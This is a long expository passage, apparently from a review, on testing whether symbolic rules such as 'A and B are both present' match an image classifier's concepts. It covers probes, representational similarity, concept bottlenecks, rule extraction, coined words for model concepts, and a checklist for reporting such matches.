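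They found a less obvious case in two-digit addition. A map seemed to locate the step in which a language model carries a 1 to the tens column. Deleting the two directions that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random directions left it at 99.1%. The directions could control the answer, but the model hardly needed them to produce it. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use them, though not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

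Another reply is to test the map on material unlike its training data. The flexible map for the recipient task failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. For a letter network, a researcher could train the map on large letters and test it on small ones, or try to fit the same map to an untrained network. A map that passed the first test and failed to fit the untrained network would be much better evidence of an internal concept than a high score on familiar pictures. Neither test would prove that the network holds the concept, and Sutter, Minder and their colleagues conclude that researchers have to decide case by case how flexible the map can be.

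### When matching behaviour is enough

Some would say that two learners can share a concept without sharing internal states. Ferri and colleagues count two learners as sharing a concept if they give the same answers to all possible examples. This definition lets a researcher compare a person with a network, even though nobody knows how to match neurons in a brain with neurons in a program. It also avoids the need to choose an alignment map, a choice that can determine the result of an internal comparison.

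The definition also suits many practical purposes. Someone who only wants to predict whether a network will accept a picture doesn't need to know whether it detects the letters separately. If the pictures will always come from the same drawing program, they only need to measure fidelity on a good random sample. Similarly, we credit people with the concept of a triangle when they sort and describe shapes correctly, without examining their brains.

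However, the behavioural definition requires agreement on every possible example, and a test covers only a sample. The network that failed on an even digit followed by an odd one seemed to share the concept "the sum is odd" when tested on familiar pairs, but it did not share it even by this definition. Evidence about internal states can help because it may show how a network will behave on untested pictures. A researcher who knew that a network subtracts the second digit's parity from the first's could predict, without running the test, that it would fail on the missing combination.

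Internal states also matter to anyone who wants to reuse or change part of a network. For example, an engineer might take the "A is present" slot from a system trained on "A and B" and use it in a program that looks for A alone. The program works only if the slot correctly indicates whether A is present. Only four of the 27 relabellings that preserve "A and B" keep that slot correct for all four letter lists.

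## Can concepts be compared without a shared list of features?

The comparisons so far relied on letter lists, or on a map from a network's activations to the letters, which someone had to choose. A researcher can instead test whether two systems treat the same pictures as similar. For example, a person and a network may both treat a picture of an A as more similar to a picture with both an A and a B than to a picture of a B alone, even if the person thinks in letters and the network computes thousands of activations.

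### Comparing tables of distances

*Representational similarity analysis* began in neuroscience. A researcher shows two systems the same items and, for each system, measures the distance between its internal states for every pair of items. She then correlates the two tables of distances. *Representational geometry* explains that this avoids comparing activity directly, which would require matching neurons in one system to units in the other. That matching is difficult and usually takes a separate set of data.

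For the letter lists over A and B, the distance can be the number of letters on which two lists differ:

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **A only** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **B only** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Both** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The diagonal is always 0 and the lower half repeats the upper half, so the correlation uses only six numbers. For a network, the researcher calculates distances between lists of activations. *THINGSvision*, a toolbox for extracting activations from neural networks, offers several distance measures, but not all suit every system. Cosine distance, for example, depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, so it is undefined if either list is (0, 0).

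Suppose a system has two slots named "A is present" and "B is present", but the first responds to B and the second to A. Its state for a picture of an A is (0, 1) instead of (1, 0). Its distance table is still the same as the correct system's, because distances don't depend on which slot is which. The correlation between the two tables is therefore 1, even though the names are swapped.

Reversing a slot, so that it records a letter's absence, doesn't change the table either. Of the 24 ways to assign the four lists to the four kinds of picture, eight give the original table and a correlation of 1, and the other 16 give a correlation of −0.5. Those eight are the solutions that Bortolotti and colleagues accept when the slots have no names. The exchange matters only if someone relies on the names, for example by reading them in an explanation.

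The method does detect some reasoning shortcuts. For example, if a system turns all three "no" lists for "A and B" into (0, 0), its distance table has zero correlation with the original.

The result also depends on which pictures the researcher shows. Suppose a network's internal state records A, B and whether the letters are large. With four pictures of large letters, one of each kind, the correlation with the letter lists is 1. Adding the same four pictures with small letters lowers the correlation to 0.73, because the network's internal state now differs between pictures that share a letter list. Even then, the table doesn't show whether the network uses size to produce its answers.

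### Matching concepts by structure alone

Representational similarity analysis requires the researcher to know which items in the two systems correspond. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, asked whether similarities alone could reveal the correspondence. If "cat" is close to "dog" among words, and cats are close to dogs among the things a child sees, the child might be able to match words to things without anyone pointing at them.

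Roads and Love built one system from words that occur near each other in web text, another from objects that appear together in about nine million images, and a third from sounds that occur together in about two million recordings. A mapping pairs every concept in one system with a concept in another. Ten concepts allow 3,628,800 mappings, only one of which is correct. Roads and Love scored each mapping by lining up the concepts it paired and measuring how well the two systems' similarity tables correlated. They sampled up to 10,000 mappings at each level of accuracy.

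More accurate mappings generally scored higher, but only with enough concepts. For text and images, the correlation between accuracy and score was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. With few concepts, many wrong mappings scored higher than the correct one. Roads and Love measured this on a scale from 0, when every wrong mapping scores higher than the correct one, to 1, when none do. With 10 concepts the value was 0.50, or 0.61 when they added the sounds as a third system. With 59 concepts it was about 0.95 with or without the sounds.

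Swapping two similar concepts, such as a pear and an apple, lowered the score by only 0.16% on average, while swapping concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin, lowered it by 1.31%. Structure can therefore identify a concept's group more reliably than the concept itself.

The method needs a similarity table for each system, covering concepts that both systems have. It can't match A and B when they are the only two concepts, because their one similarity fits both mappings equally well. Adding letters might not help. If a drawing program includes each letter independently and equally often, every letter appears with every other letter at the same rate, so no letter has a distinctive pattern. A network may represent E and F as similar because of their shapes, but the letter lists contain no matching similarity.

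Roads and Love knew the correct mapping and tested whether it stood out, so they didn't have to search through all the possibilities. They built their main image system from labels for the objects in each picture, which makes it more like a letter list than a bitmap. They also reported fairly high scores for a system derived from pixels, which is better evidence that the approach could work when one learner uses pixels and the other uses symbols.

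### Comparing a classifier's confusions with a human hierarchy

A classifier's uncertainty is another clue to what it treats as similar. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) compares this uncertainty with a hierarchy that people already use, such as one that places oaks and maples under "trees".

*Abstraction match* measures how much a classifier's uncertainty falls when its probabilities are added up within broader groups, averaged over many pictures. Suppose a classifier gives three kinds of tree probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. Its uncertainty is 1.37 bits, which falls to 0 when the three are combined into "trees" at 100%. If the same probabilities were spread over an elephant, a mushroom and a bus, which belong to different groups, the uncertainty would stay at 1.37 bits. A second measure, *concept co-confusion*, shows which pairs of concepts the classifier often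 confuses.

One test used a classifier with 67.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 100 classes in groups of five. In nearly half of all cases, the classifier was confident about a single class or group, but these cases included only 18% of its mistakes. About half of its mistakes came from pictures for which its predictions included at least four unrelated concepts. Most of its mistakes were therefore more serious than confusing two similar classes, such as two kinds of tree.

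The hierarchy fitted some groups much better than others. For pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, grouping the classes as "people" removed 74% of the classifier's uncertainty. One group of vehicles fitted poorly, but Boggust and colleagues point out that the dataset splits vehicles into two groups arbitrarily, to keep five classes in each. The classifier also confused sharks with whales and dolphins, which look like sharks but belong to a different biological group. A poor match can therefore be a reason to change the hierarchy instead of the classifier.

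This method needs a suitable hierarchy and a probability for each of many classes. A letter network that answers only "yes" or "no" doesn't provide enough information, though one that named letters could show whether it confuses E with F. The method also reveals little when a classifier is confident. A classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them could give the right answer with no uncertainty to analyse. The method would also miss the errors of a classifier that confidently called every oak a maple and every maple an oak, although checking its accuracy would reveal them.

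### Changing one concept at a time

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) define alignment by what happens when someone changes a concept. They imagine giving a person a set of knobs, one for each of the person's concepts, and a display of the machine's variables. If turning the knob for A changes one variable in a predictable way, the person can call that variable "A".

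Formally, let G₁, G₂ and so on be the person's concepts, and let Mⱼ be one of the machine's variables. The variables are aligned with the concepts if each can be written as

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ),

where π(j) is the number of the one concept that Mⱼ tracks, μⱼ is a function and Nⱼ is random noise. Every concept must have at least one variable that tracks it. Mⱼ must stay the same when other concepts change but its own doesn't. On average, it must also either always rise or always fall as its concept increases. A variable for letter size that rose from small to medium letters and then fell for large ones would fail this condition, because the person couldn't easily tell what its values meant.

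Slots satisfy the definition even if they are exchanged. The person turns the knob for A, sees the second slot change, and names that slot "A", which corrects an exchange that can't be seen in a distance table. A slot that turns on only when both letters are present fails, because either knob can change it.

The definition also excludes *concept leakage*, in which a variable carries information about a concept it is not supposed to represent. Marconato and colleagues describe a model that learned the shape and size of simple figures from correctly labelled pictures, with every figure in the centre. When the figures moved towards the corners, the variables for shape and size also carried information about the figures' position. Checking the variables against labels for shape and size can miss this.

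To apply the test, a researcher has to know the person's concepts and be able to change each one separately. This is easy with a program that can add an A to a picture without changing anything else, but much harder with photographs. The researcher also needs pictures labelled with the person's concepts. Matching ℓ yes-or-no concepts to the machine's variables may take only about ℓ labelled examples if the variables are aligned with the concepts, but up to 2^ℓ if they aren't. For 26 letters, that means about 26 examples if they are aligned and up to about 67 million if they aren't.

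A system can pass without using the aligned variables to produce its answers. The unused neuron in *Parasite Features* would pass if it recorded A correctly. The test can also miss a difference in how concepts affect one another. For example, a person knows that heating metal changes its colour, but a machine could have variables that track temperature and colour perfectly with no causal connection between them. Changing the machine's temperature variable directly would then leave its colour variable unchanged. To detect this, Marconato and colleagues add a causal abstraction condition, which requires matching changes to the person's concepts and the machine's variables to have matching effects.

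The paper's results are mathematical proofs, so they don't show how often trained networks pass. The paper also found no existing measure of alignment that worked for concepts that influence one another.

### The same drawing as pixels and as coordinates

When a person's rule doesn't match a network, the letter list may have left something out, or the two learners may handle their formats differently. The drawing study by Freitas and colleagues helps separate these causes because both of its formats, bitmaps and pen-stroke coordinates, contain the whole drawing.

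The sketches came from *Quick, Draw!*, a game in which people had 20 seconds to draw an object. The researchers chose about 50 drawings of each of 20 objects, all of which the game's network had recognised. They simplified each drawing in steps by replacing parts of its strokes with straight segments. One drawing of a car went from 48 segments to 17, then 12, then 7. Each of the six vision-language models had to name the object in 10,948 drawings in each format, without a list of answers to choose from. A more specific answer, such as "police car" for a car, counted as correct.

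The *teaching size* of an object is the smallest number of segments in any drawing of it that a model recognises reliably, here in at least 25 of 50 attempts. The table shows average accuracy for the six models on all versions of the drawings, and the range of teaching sizes across models.

| Object | Accuracy, bitmaps | Accuracy, coordinates | Teaching size, bitmaps | Teaching size, coordinates |
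|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 61% | 35% | 5–6 | 3–6 |
| Cat | 63% | 22% | 9–11 | 7–21 |
| Envelope | 55% | 7% | 5–6 | 4–5 (five models) |
| Fish | 32% | 8% | 5–9 | 8–15 (three models) |
| Car | 15% | 1% | 10–25 | 31 (one model) |
| Television | 59% | 0% | 5–7 | none |

These figures come from the paper's detailed tables, which are sometimes inconsistent with its text. For example, according to the text, no model recognised a car from coordinates, but in the tables GPT-4 Turbo did.

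Accuracy was far lower with coordinates than with bitmaps for nearly every object. It reached about 50% with bitmaps for drawings with 30 or more segments, but more detail hardly helped with coordinates, where accuracy levelled off at around 8%. Missing information can't explain the gap, so the models were much worse at using coordinates.

Across all six models, there were 32 cases in which a model recognised an object reliably in both formats. The model needed fewer segments with the bitmap in 20 of them, fewer with the coordinates in nine, and the same number in three. The average was 7.5 segments for bitmaps and 12.2 for coordinates. Most of the exceptions were houses and envelopes, which have simple outlines.

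The claim that both formats rank the objects similarly is based on Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if they are opposite. The published values seem to treat some tied objects as ranked, so the table also gives values recalculated from the teaching sizes with the standard correction for ties.

| Model | Objects compared | Rank correlation, published | Rank correlation, corrected for ties | Correlation of accuracy, all 20 objects |
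|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pixtral Large | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The two perfect scores are weak evidence because one rests on three objects and the other on only two, which would be in the same order half the time by chance. The comparison also leaves out every object that a model couldn't recognise reliably from coordinates. Televisions were among the simplest objects as bitmaps, but no model ever recognised one from coordinates, so they don't count against the claim. Freitas and colleagues consider the correlation of accuracy more robust because it covers all 20 objects. This correlation is positive for every model, which supports a moderate similarity between the formats.

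The results for televisions don't rule out the first explanation, that the models link both formats internally, because a model might fail to interpret the coordinates and so never reach the shared representation. A researcher could test this explanation on an open model by recording its activations for the same drawings in both formats and correlating the two tables of distances between drawings.

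The researchers' other explanation is that some objects are simpler in any format. Their way of simplifying the drawings could contribute to this, because it straightened strokes but never removed any. A drawing with eight strokes always kept at least eight segments in both formats, so an object that people usually draw with many strokes would tend to have a large teaching size in both, however a model represented it.

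Guessing may also affect the results. When models named the wrong object from coordinates, they tended to choose one with a common name. The correlation between how often they gave a name wrongly and how common that name is in books was 0.91 for coordinates and 0.43 for bitmaps. Claude named a house from three segments in 26 of 50 attempts, which may be due as much to a tendency to guess "house" as to the drawing. The researchers found similar rank correlations after adjusting for word frequency, but a model's most frequent guesses need not follow word frequency closely.

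Newer models have replaced all six, so the low accuracy with coordinates does not show what current models can do. Finding out whether they rank the objects similarly in both formats would require a new test.

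## How can the mismatch be reduced or allowed for?

The rule "A and B are both present" agrees with the example network on 94.5% of pictures, and no other rule over the two letters does better. A researcher can report which pictures make up the other 5.5%, give the learner more details to reason with, or train a new network that has to use the letters to reach its answer. If a person is meant to learn the rule, she can also build a better model of what that person notices.

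### Drawing many pictures for each letter list

The researcher can measure the mismatch by having the drawing program make many pictures for each letter list, with random sizes, angles and positions, and running the network on all of them. With 300 pictures per list, a typical result for the example network would look like this:

| Letters present | "Yes" answers out of 300 | 95% interval for the share of "yes" | Agreement with "A and B" |
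|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0–1.3% | 100% |
| B only | 6 | 0.9–4.3% | 98% |
| A only | 30 | 7.1–13.9% | 90% |
| Both | 270 | 86.1–92.9% | 90% |

How many pictures she needs depends on whether the cell is mixed. To estimate a share p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, she needs about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p)/m².

For a cell like "A only", with p near 0.10, she needs 139 pictures for a margin of five percentage points. If she has no idea what p is, she should plan for the worst case, p = 0.5, which takes 385. Halving the margin quadruples the number of pictures needed.

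If every picture she tests in a cell gets the same answer, she needs a different calculation to find how many exceptions she could have missed. If a share q of the cell's pictures would get the other answer, n random pictures would all miss them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 59 pictures for q = 5% and at 299 pictures for q = 1%. To keep the risk below 5% for all four cells together, she can set a limit of 1.25% for each cell, which raises the numbers to 86 and 437.

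This takes little computation for a small network and a short alphabet. Ten letters give 1,024 lists, or about 60,000 pictures at 59 per list. With 26 letters the total is about four billion pictures, so she would have to test either a random sample of lists or only those that occur in use. With photographs, someone also has to collect the pictures and check what they contain.

She can then make no prediction for cells that are too mixed. Suppose she predicts an answer only if the interval shows that the network gives it to at least 95% of the cell's pictures. In the table, "neither" and "B only" pass, while "A only" and "both" fail. This reduces the rule to "the network answers no if there is no A", which is right for 99% of the pictures it covers but covers only half of all pictures and never predicts a "yes". If she lowers the threshold to 85%, all four cells pass and she can keep the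 whole rule, with its fidelity of 94.5%. A strict threshold suits someone who will act on the prediction without checking it. Otherwise, keeping every cell and stating the share is probably more useful, as in "yes for about 90% of pictures with both letters".

Random drawing often misses rare details. If the network fails only when the B is among the smallest 0.1% of sizes, 300 random pictures have about a one in four chance of including such a B. She can guard against this by also drawing letters at regular steps across the whole range of sizes and angles, including both ends. She should report the results on those pictures separately, because their mix of sizes and angles differs from the mix in use.

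### Adding the detail that splits a cell

Testing within cells measures the mismatch but doesn't reduce it. To reduce it, the researcher can compare the pictures in a mixed cell that got "yes" with those that got "no" and look for a detail that separates them. She then adds that detail to the list, measures again on new pictures, and repeats the process.

Suppose that the pictures of A alone that get a "yes" are exactly those with a large A. Adding "A is large" to the vocabulary splits this cell into one part where the network always says "yes" and another where it always says "no". Agreement in the cell rises from 0.90 to 1.00. If the size of the A doesn't change the majority answer when a B is present, the ceiling rises from 0.945 to

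(1.00 + 0.98 + 1.00 + 0.90)/4 = 0.97.

If the network also says "no" to two-letter pictures exactly when the B is small, adding "B is small" raises the ceiling to 0.995.

Each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of lists, so k features give 2ᵏ. Two letters give four lists, adding "A is large" makes eight, and adding "B is small" makes 16. Only nine of the 16 can occur, because an absent A can't be large and an absent B can't be small. Details that apply to every picture, such as thick strokes or a grey background, double the number of lists that can occur. Adding ten of these details to the two letters would give 4,096 lists, which would need about 1.2 million pictures at 299 per list. The rule also gets harder to learn, because "A and B" has become "A with a B that isn't small, or a large A alone".

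The ceiling is a poor guide to which detail to add next. Suppose instead that the network says "yes" to an A alone exactly when it leans left and sits in the top fifth of the picture, and that half of the As lean left, whatever their position. Adding only "A leans left" splits the cell into one part with 20% "yes" answers and another with none. The majority answer is "no" in both, so the ceiling stays at 0.945. Adding only the position doesn't raise it either, but adding both raises it to 0.97. A researcher who tried one detail at a time and kept only those that raised the ceiling would discard both. Conditional entropy avoids this, because the lean alone reduces the uncertainty in the cell from 0.47 to 0.36 bits.

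She also needs to restrict what counts as a detail. Adding the network's own output to the list would raise the ceiling to 100% and explain nothing. A useful detail is one that people can recognise in a new picture without running the network.

Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, trained three networks to distinguish normal faces from faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places. Every picture contained the same parts, so a list of parts alone could not distinguish the two kinds of face. Half of the test faces were normal and the networks were over 99% accurate, so a rule based only on that list could match the networks' answers for at most about 50% of the faces.

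Rabold and colleagues therefore added spatial relations. They trained detectors to find each part from the network's activations, worked out which parts were above or to the left of others, and passed these facts to a program that searches for logical rules. For two of the three networks, the program found the rule that a face is normal if the nose is above the mouth and some third part is above the nose. Across all three, the rules matched the network's answer on 99.05% to 99.75% of 1,998 test pictures. The program had learned the rules from 100 of the test pictures, but excluding those would lower the scores by at most about 0.05 percentage points.

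The rule leaves out the second eye. This doesn't matter if the scrambled faces only rearrange the four parts among their usual four places, because when the nose is above the mouth and below another part, the eyes must be in their usual places. But a face with one eye on its chin would also satisfy the rule, and the test pictures may not show how the networks respond to such a face.

Adding new vocabulary can take a lot of labelling. For each facial part, the detectors needed 500 pictures with the part's outline marked. Rabold (2024), in *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains*, describes a method that needs less labelling, in which a user labels up to ten important patches in each of four pictures and a program looks for similar patches in others. The matches were loose. For cats' eyes, the average similarity between the labelled examples and the best match in new pictures was 0.35,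 where 1 would be a perfect match.

A search can have the right vocabulary and still fail to find the right rule. In another of Rabold's experiments, a "tower" was a blue block with a green and a cyan block stacked on it in either order. The program could use colours and spatial relations, but only for the few image parts that mattered most to the classifier's decision. Given three parts, it explained one tower as "a cyan block on another block", and given four, as "a cyan block above a blue block". Both statements are true of every tower, but also of many pictures that aren't towers.

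Comparing pairs of pictures from one cell that are nearly alike but get different answers may help to find the missing detail. The thesis also reports a study in which people rated kinds of explanation on a five-point scale. They rated near misses highest for learning what a concept excludes, at 4.30 for family relations and 3.95 for drawings of arches. A general rule scored 2.95 and 3.25, respectively.

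### Extracting rules from a network's filters

A researcher can start from the features the network has already learned instead of guessing which details matter. Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022), in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, use the filters in the last convolutional layer as the vocabulary. For each picture, they add up the strength of each filter's responses and record "true" if the total is above that filter's average on the training pictures, or "false" otherwise. A decision tree then learns to predict the network's answer from these values. Each path through the tree is a rule with at most three conditions.

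They applied this to photographs of men and women and to two sets of chest X-rays, one for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and one for COVID-19.

| Task | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the rules | Fidelity of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | 93.0% | 87.3% | 91.1% |
| Pleural effusion | 95.4% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| COVID-19 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The symbols in these rules have no meaning at first. One rule for the photographs read "not QE, not DD, and LC: female", where each pair of letters stood for a filter. To name a filter, Ngan and colleagues looked at where it responded in the ten pictures that activated it most, then compared the pictures with the strongest and weakest responses. QE responded around the jaw, and the faces with the strongest responses had angular jaws, so they interpreted "not QE" as "round jaw". The rule's fidelity doesn't depend on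 the filter's name, so a wrong name wouldn't change it.

Many filters were hard to name. In the networks for pleural effusion, 66% of the response maps had no clear link to a region of the body. One such filter appeared in a high-fidelity rule for COVID-19 and turned out to track how grey the image was. The COVID-19 X-rays came from a different collection from the healthy ones, so greyness could have helped the network tell the collections apart. Examining the rule brought to light this possible fault, which was not apparent from the network's 98.6% accuracy.

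It is less certain whether the network depended on greyness. When the researchers switched off all the filters without a clear region, the accuracy of the COVID-19 networks hardly changed. Like a probe, the decision tree may have picked up information that the network doesn't use. Switching off only the filter linked to greyness would be a more direct test.

### Coining words for a network's concepts

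"Angular jaw" may be a misleading name even if it fits most of the pictures. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that familiar words encourage researchers to see human concepts in a network. Their example is a unit in a language model that researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well. They propose new words, general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative, to remind readers that the machine's concept probably differs from their own.

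One objection to coining words is that ordinary language can already describe any concept, at length if necessary. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are hard to use and to combine with other words. The objection seems right so far for the letter network, because "A is large" is short and clear, and a new word would add nothing. A coined word becomes useful when people can see what a group of pictures has in common but can't describe it briefly.

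Researchers tested the idea by adding a new word to a language model and adjusting only the numbers that represent that word. Each training pair contrasted an answer that fitted the word's intended meaning with one that didn't. One word stood for what the model itself considered a good answer, based on its ratings of its own answers. Requests for "extremely good" answers in this sense produced an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good". The difference is modest, but the word also helped reveal that the answers the model rated lowest were often refusals. When asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, the model refused.

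In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a model to explain its new words. They then replaced each word in the prompt with the model's explanation and checked whether it had the same effect. For seven simple concepts, such as flattery or short answers, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples, and the explanations closed 83%. Some explanations did much worse than this average. A word that made the model use "like" very often closed the whole gap, but the model's explanation of it closed only 32%.

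Some explanations worked for models but made little sense to people. The model listed "lack" when asked for synonyms of a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a different model's median fell from 37 to 4. A person who read "lack" as a description of the concept would have misunderstood it. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

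These experiments used language models, which accept words as input. A letter network accepts only pictures, so a coined word would have to help the person predicting the network's output. The researcher could call the pictures of A alone that get a "yes" *zups*, show people some zups and some other pictures of A, and ask them to sort new ones. If they succeed, the researcher can add "zup" to the vocabulary even though nobody can define it. If they fail, the word means only that the network outputs "yes". There is some evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts from examples. Hewitt and colleagues cite work in which four top chess grandmasters learned new concepts taken from AlphaZero, a chess program.

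### Making the network work through the letters

The approaches so far leave the network as it is. An engineer could instead train a *concept bottleneck model*, a network that first scores each named concept and then computes its answer from those scores alone. For the letter images, the first part of the network would turn the bitmap into two scores, one for "A is present" and one for "B is present", and the second part would turn those scores into "yes" or "no". Training uses pictures labelled with both the correct concepts and the correct answer.

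If each score were always 0 or 1, the answer would be an exact rule over the scores, but the scores could still be wrong about the picture. Suppose the final rule is "A and B", each detector finds its letter in 95% of the pictures that contain it, the misses are independent, and there are no false alarms. The network then outputs "yes" for only about 90% (0.95 × 0.95) of the pictures with both letters. If the four combinations of A and B being present or absent are equally common, "A and B" has 100% fidelity when a learner applies it to the scores and about 97.6% when they apply it to the letters actually in the picture. Some mismatch remains with the bottleneck, but the engineer can now trace all of it to the detectors and measure it for each letter.

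In practice, the scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1, which can carry more information than whether a letter is present. Suppose the score for A is 0.95 when the A is large and 0.75 when it is small. A user would read both scores as "present", and checking the detector against correct labels would reveal no mistakes. But the second part of the network can still learn to answer "yes" to an A alone whenever its score is above 0.9. A user who reads "A present, B absent" would predict "no" and be wrong for every large A. Marconato and colleagues found this problem, called concept leakage, in scores for shape and size.

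Several design changes can limit leakage, but each has a weakness. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 leaves only four patterns for two letters, so the exact score for A can no longer reveal the letter's size. With 26 letters, however, there are enough patterns to encode the size in the scores for other letters. For example, if Q never affects the correct answer, a network trained all at once could mark Q as present whenever an A is small.

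Training the detectors on letter labels alone, and freezing them before training the second part, removes the reward for misusing the Q. Rounding is still needed, because a detector that has learned only to find As may be more confident about large ones, and the second part could use that difference.

Both measures can also make the network less accurate. In the letter-image task, the correct answers depend only on the letters, so the network loses nothing it needs if the detectors work well. With photographs or X-rays, the list of concepts is rarely complete, and leaked information may have helped the network get the right answer. An engineer can allow for this by adding an unnamed score to carry whatever the named concepts leave out. She can then replace that score with its value for a random picture and count how often the network's answer changes. If it changes often, the named concepts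 explain only part of what the network does.

Concept bottleneck models depend on concept labels. A program that draws the letters can also record their labels, but labeling each picture by hand takes an expert a lot of work. Correct labels also help prevent reasoning shortcuts, which training on answers alone allows. The larger drawback is that a concept bottleneck model is a new network, and someone who has to explain a network already in use can't explain a different one instead.

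### Modelling what the learner notices

Telling human learners that only the letters matter makes them more like the simulated learner from the letter-image experiments. Alternatively, researchers can make the simulated learner more like people by giving it features learned from pictures instead of a hand-written list.

Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) used such features in *What Makes a Good Example?* to model how people teach. They showed 24 adults pictures of invented creatures that changed gradually from one form to another, and asked them to choose one, two or three to teach someone the species. People who could choose only one most often chose the creature in the middle of the range. With two or three, they chose creatures further apart than chance would predict.

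The researchers then described each picture by the activations of a network trained on photographs and compared several ways of choosing creatures. Choosing them so that every creature closely resembled at least one of those chosen matched people's choices best, with or without a preference for variety. Picking only the most typical creatures, or only the most different ones, matched less well. This suggests that network features can replace a hand-made list, but the creatures varied along a single line, so the features needed to capture little more than their order. The study also concerns what teachers choose, and a learner may not see the same things in the pictures.

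Features from a network also have a weakness, because the network may respond to one-pixel shifts that people can't see. A simulated learner built on such a network might predict that people will notice them.

*Bayesian teaching* combines a model of the learner with a rule for choosing examples. The teacher prefers a set of examples to the extent that the simulated learner, after seeing it, gives the answer that the teacher wants. In the version tested in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, the wanted answer is the classifier's own, including its mistakes:

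P(examples | picture, answer) ∝ L(answer | picture, examples),

where L is the probability that the simulated learner gives that answer. The classifier was ResNet-50, and the simulated learner was the same network with a different last layer. People saw a photograph and two possible labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and had to predict which one the classifier had chosen. Some also saw two examples of each category and maps of the areas that had influenced the classifier.

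The classifier had misclassified two thirds of the photographs. A person who recognised every object and assumed that the classifier did too would therefore have a fidelity of only 33%.

| | No explanation (76 people) | Examples and maps (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Correct answers predicted (sensitivity) | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Mistakes predicted (specificity) | 32.5% | 44.0% |

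As the researchers had expected, people without an explanation behaved much as if they were projecting their own reading onto the classifier. Explanations reduced this tendency, but people who received them still missed more than half of the mistakes.

The explanations' benefit in ordinary use would depend on how often the classifier is wrong. They raised specificity by 11.4 percentage points and lowered sensitivity by 6.4. Fidelity rose from 49.8% to 55.0%, largely because the test included an unusually high share of mistakes. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same for other mixes of pictures, the explanations would improve fidelity only for a classifier that was wrong more than about 36% of the time. For one that was right 90% of the time, fidelity would fall from about 80% to 75%, though catching more mistakes may justify that loss.

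People also differ from simulated learners in which features they favour. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* describes an experiment with Boolean concepts such as "red" or "red circle", in pictures that varied in size, colour, shape and border. The researchers trained a student network on random examples, then trained a teacher network to choose two examples for it. In 87% of cases, the teacher's two examples had nothing in common except what the concept required, compared with 36% for random pairs. Forty people who saw the teacher's examples classified new pictures with 76% accuracy, compared with 71% for another 40 who saw random examples and 50% for guessing.

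The researchers remark in their discussion that people gave colour too much weight, but they give no figure for this. A teacher could measure such preferences by showing people examples that fit two rules, such as "red" and "circle", and recording which rule they apply to new pictures. For letters, the competing rules might be "the A is large" and "there is an A". If people favour size, a teacher who wants them to learn "A and B" should show large and small letters under both answers. A teacher who wants them to predict a network that responds to size should instead make the size difference between the two answers easy to see.

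### A checklist for reporting a match

A report that a symbolic rule matches an image classifier should include:

- how the researcher turned pictures into letter lists, and how often people looking at the same pictures would write the same list;
- where the pictures came from, with the range of sizes, angles and styles and the share of pictures in each cell;
- the number of pictures tested in each cell, the share that got a "yes", and the uncertainty of that share;
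- which cells were too mixed for a verdict, and the threshold that decided this;
- the rule's fidelity on new pictures, next to the estimated ceiling and the score of someone who always gives the more common answer;
- every detail added to the vocabulary, how many others the researcher tried, and whether people can recognise it without running the network;
- for concepts taken from inside a network, the evidence for each name, and whether the scores carry anything besides the named concept;
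- for rules that people learned, how well they predicted the classifier's correct answers and its mistakes, given separately and compared with people who saw no explanation.
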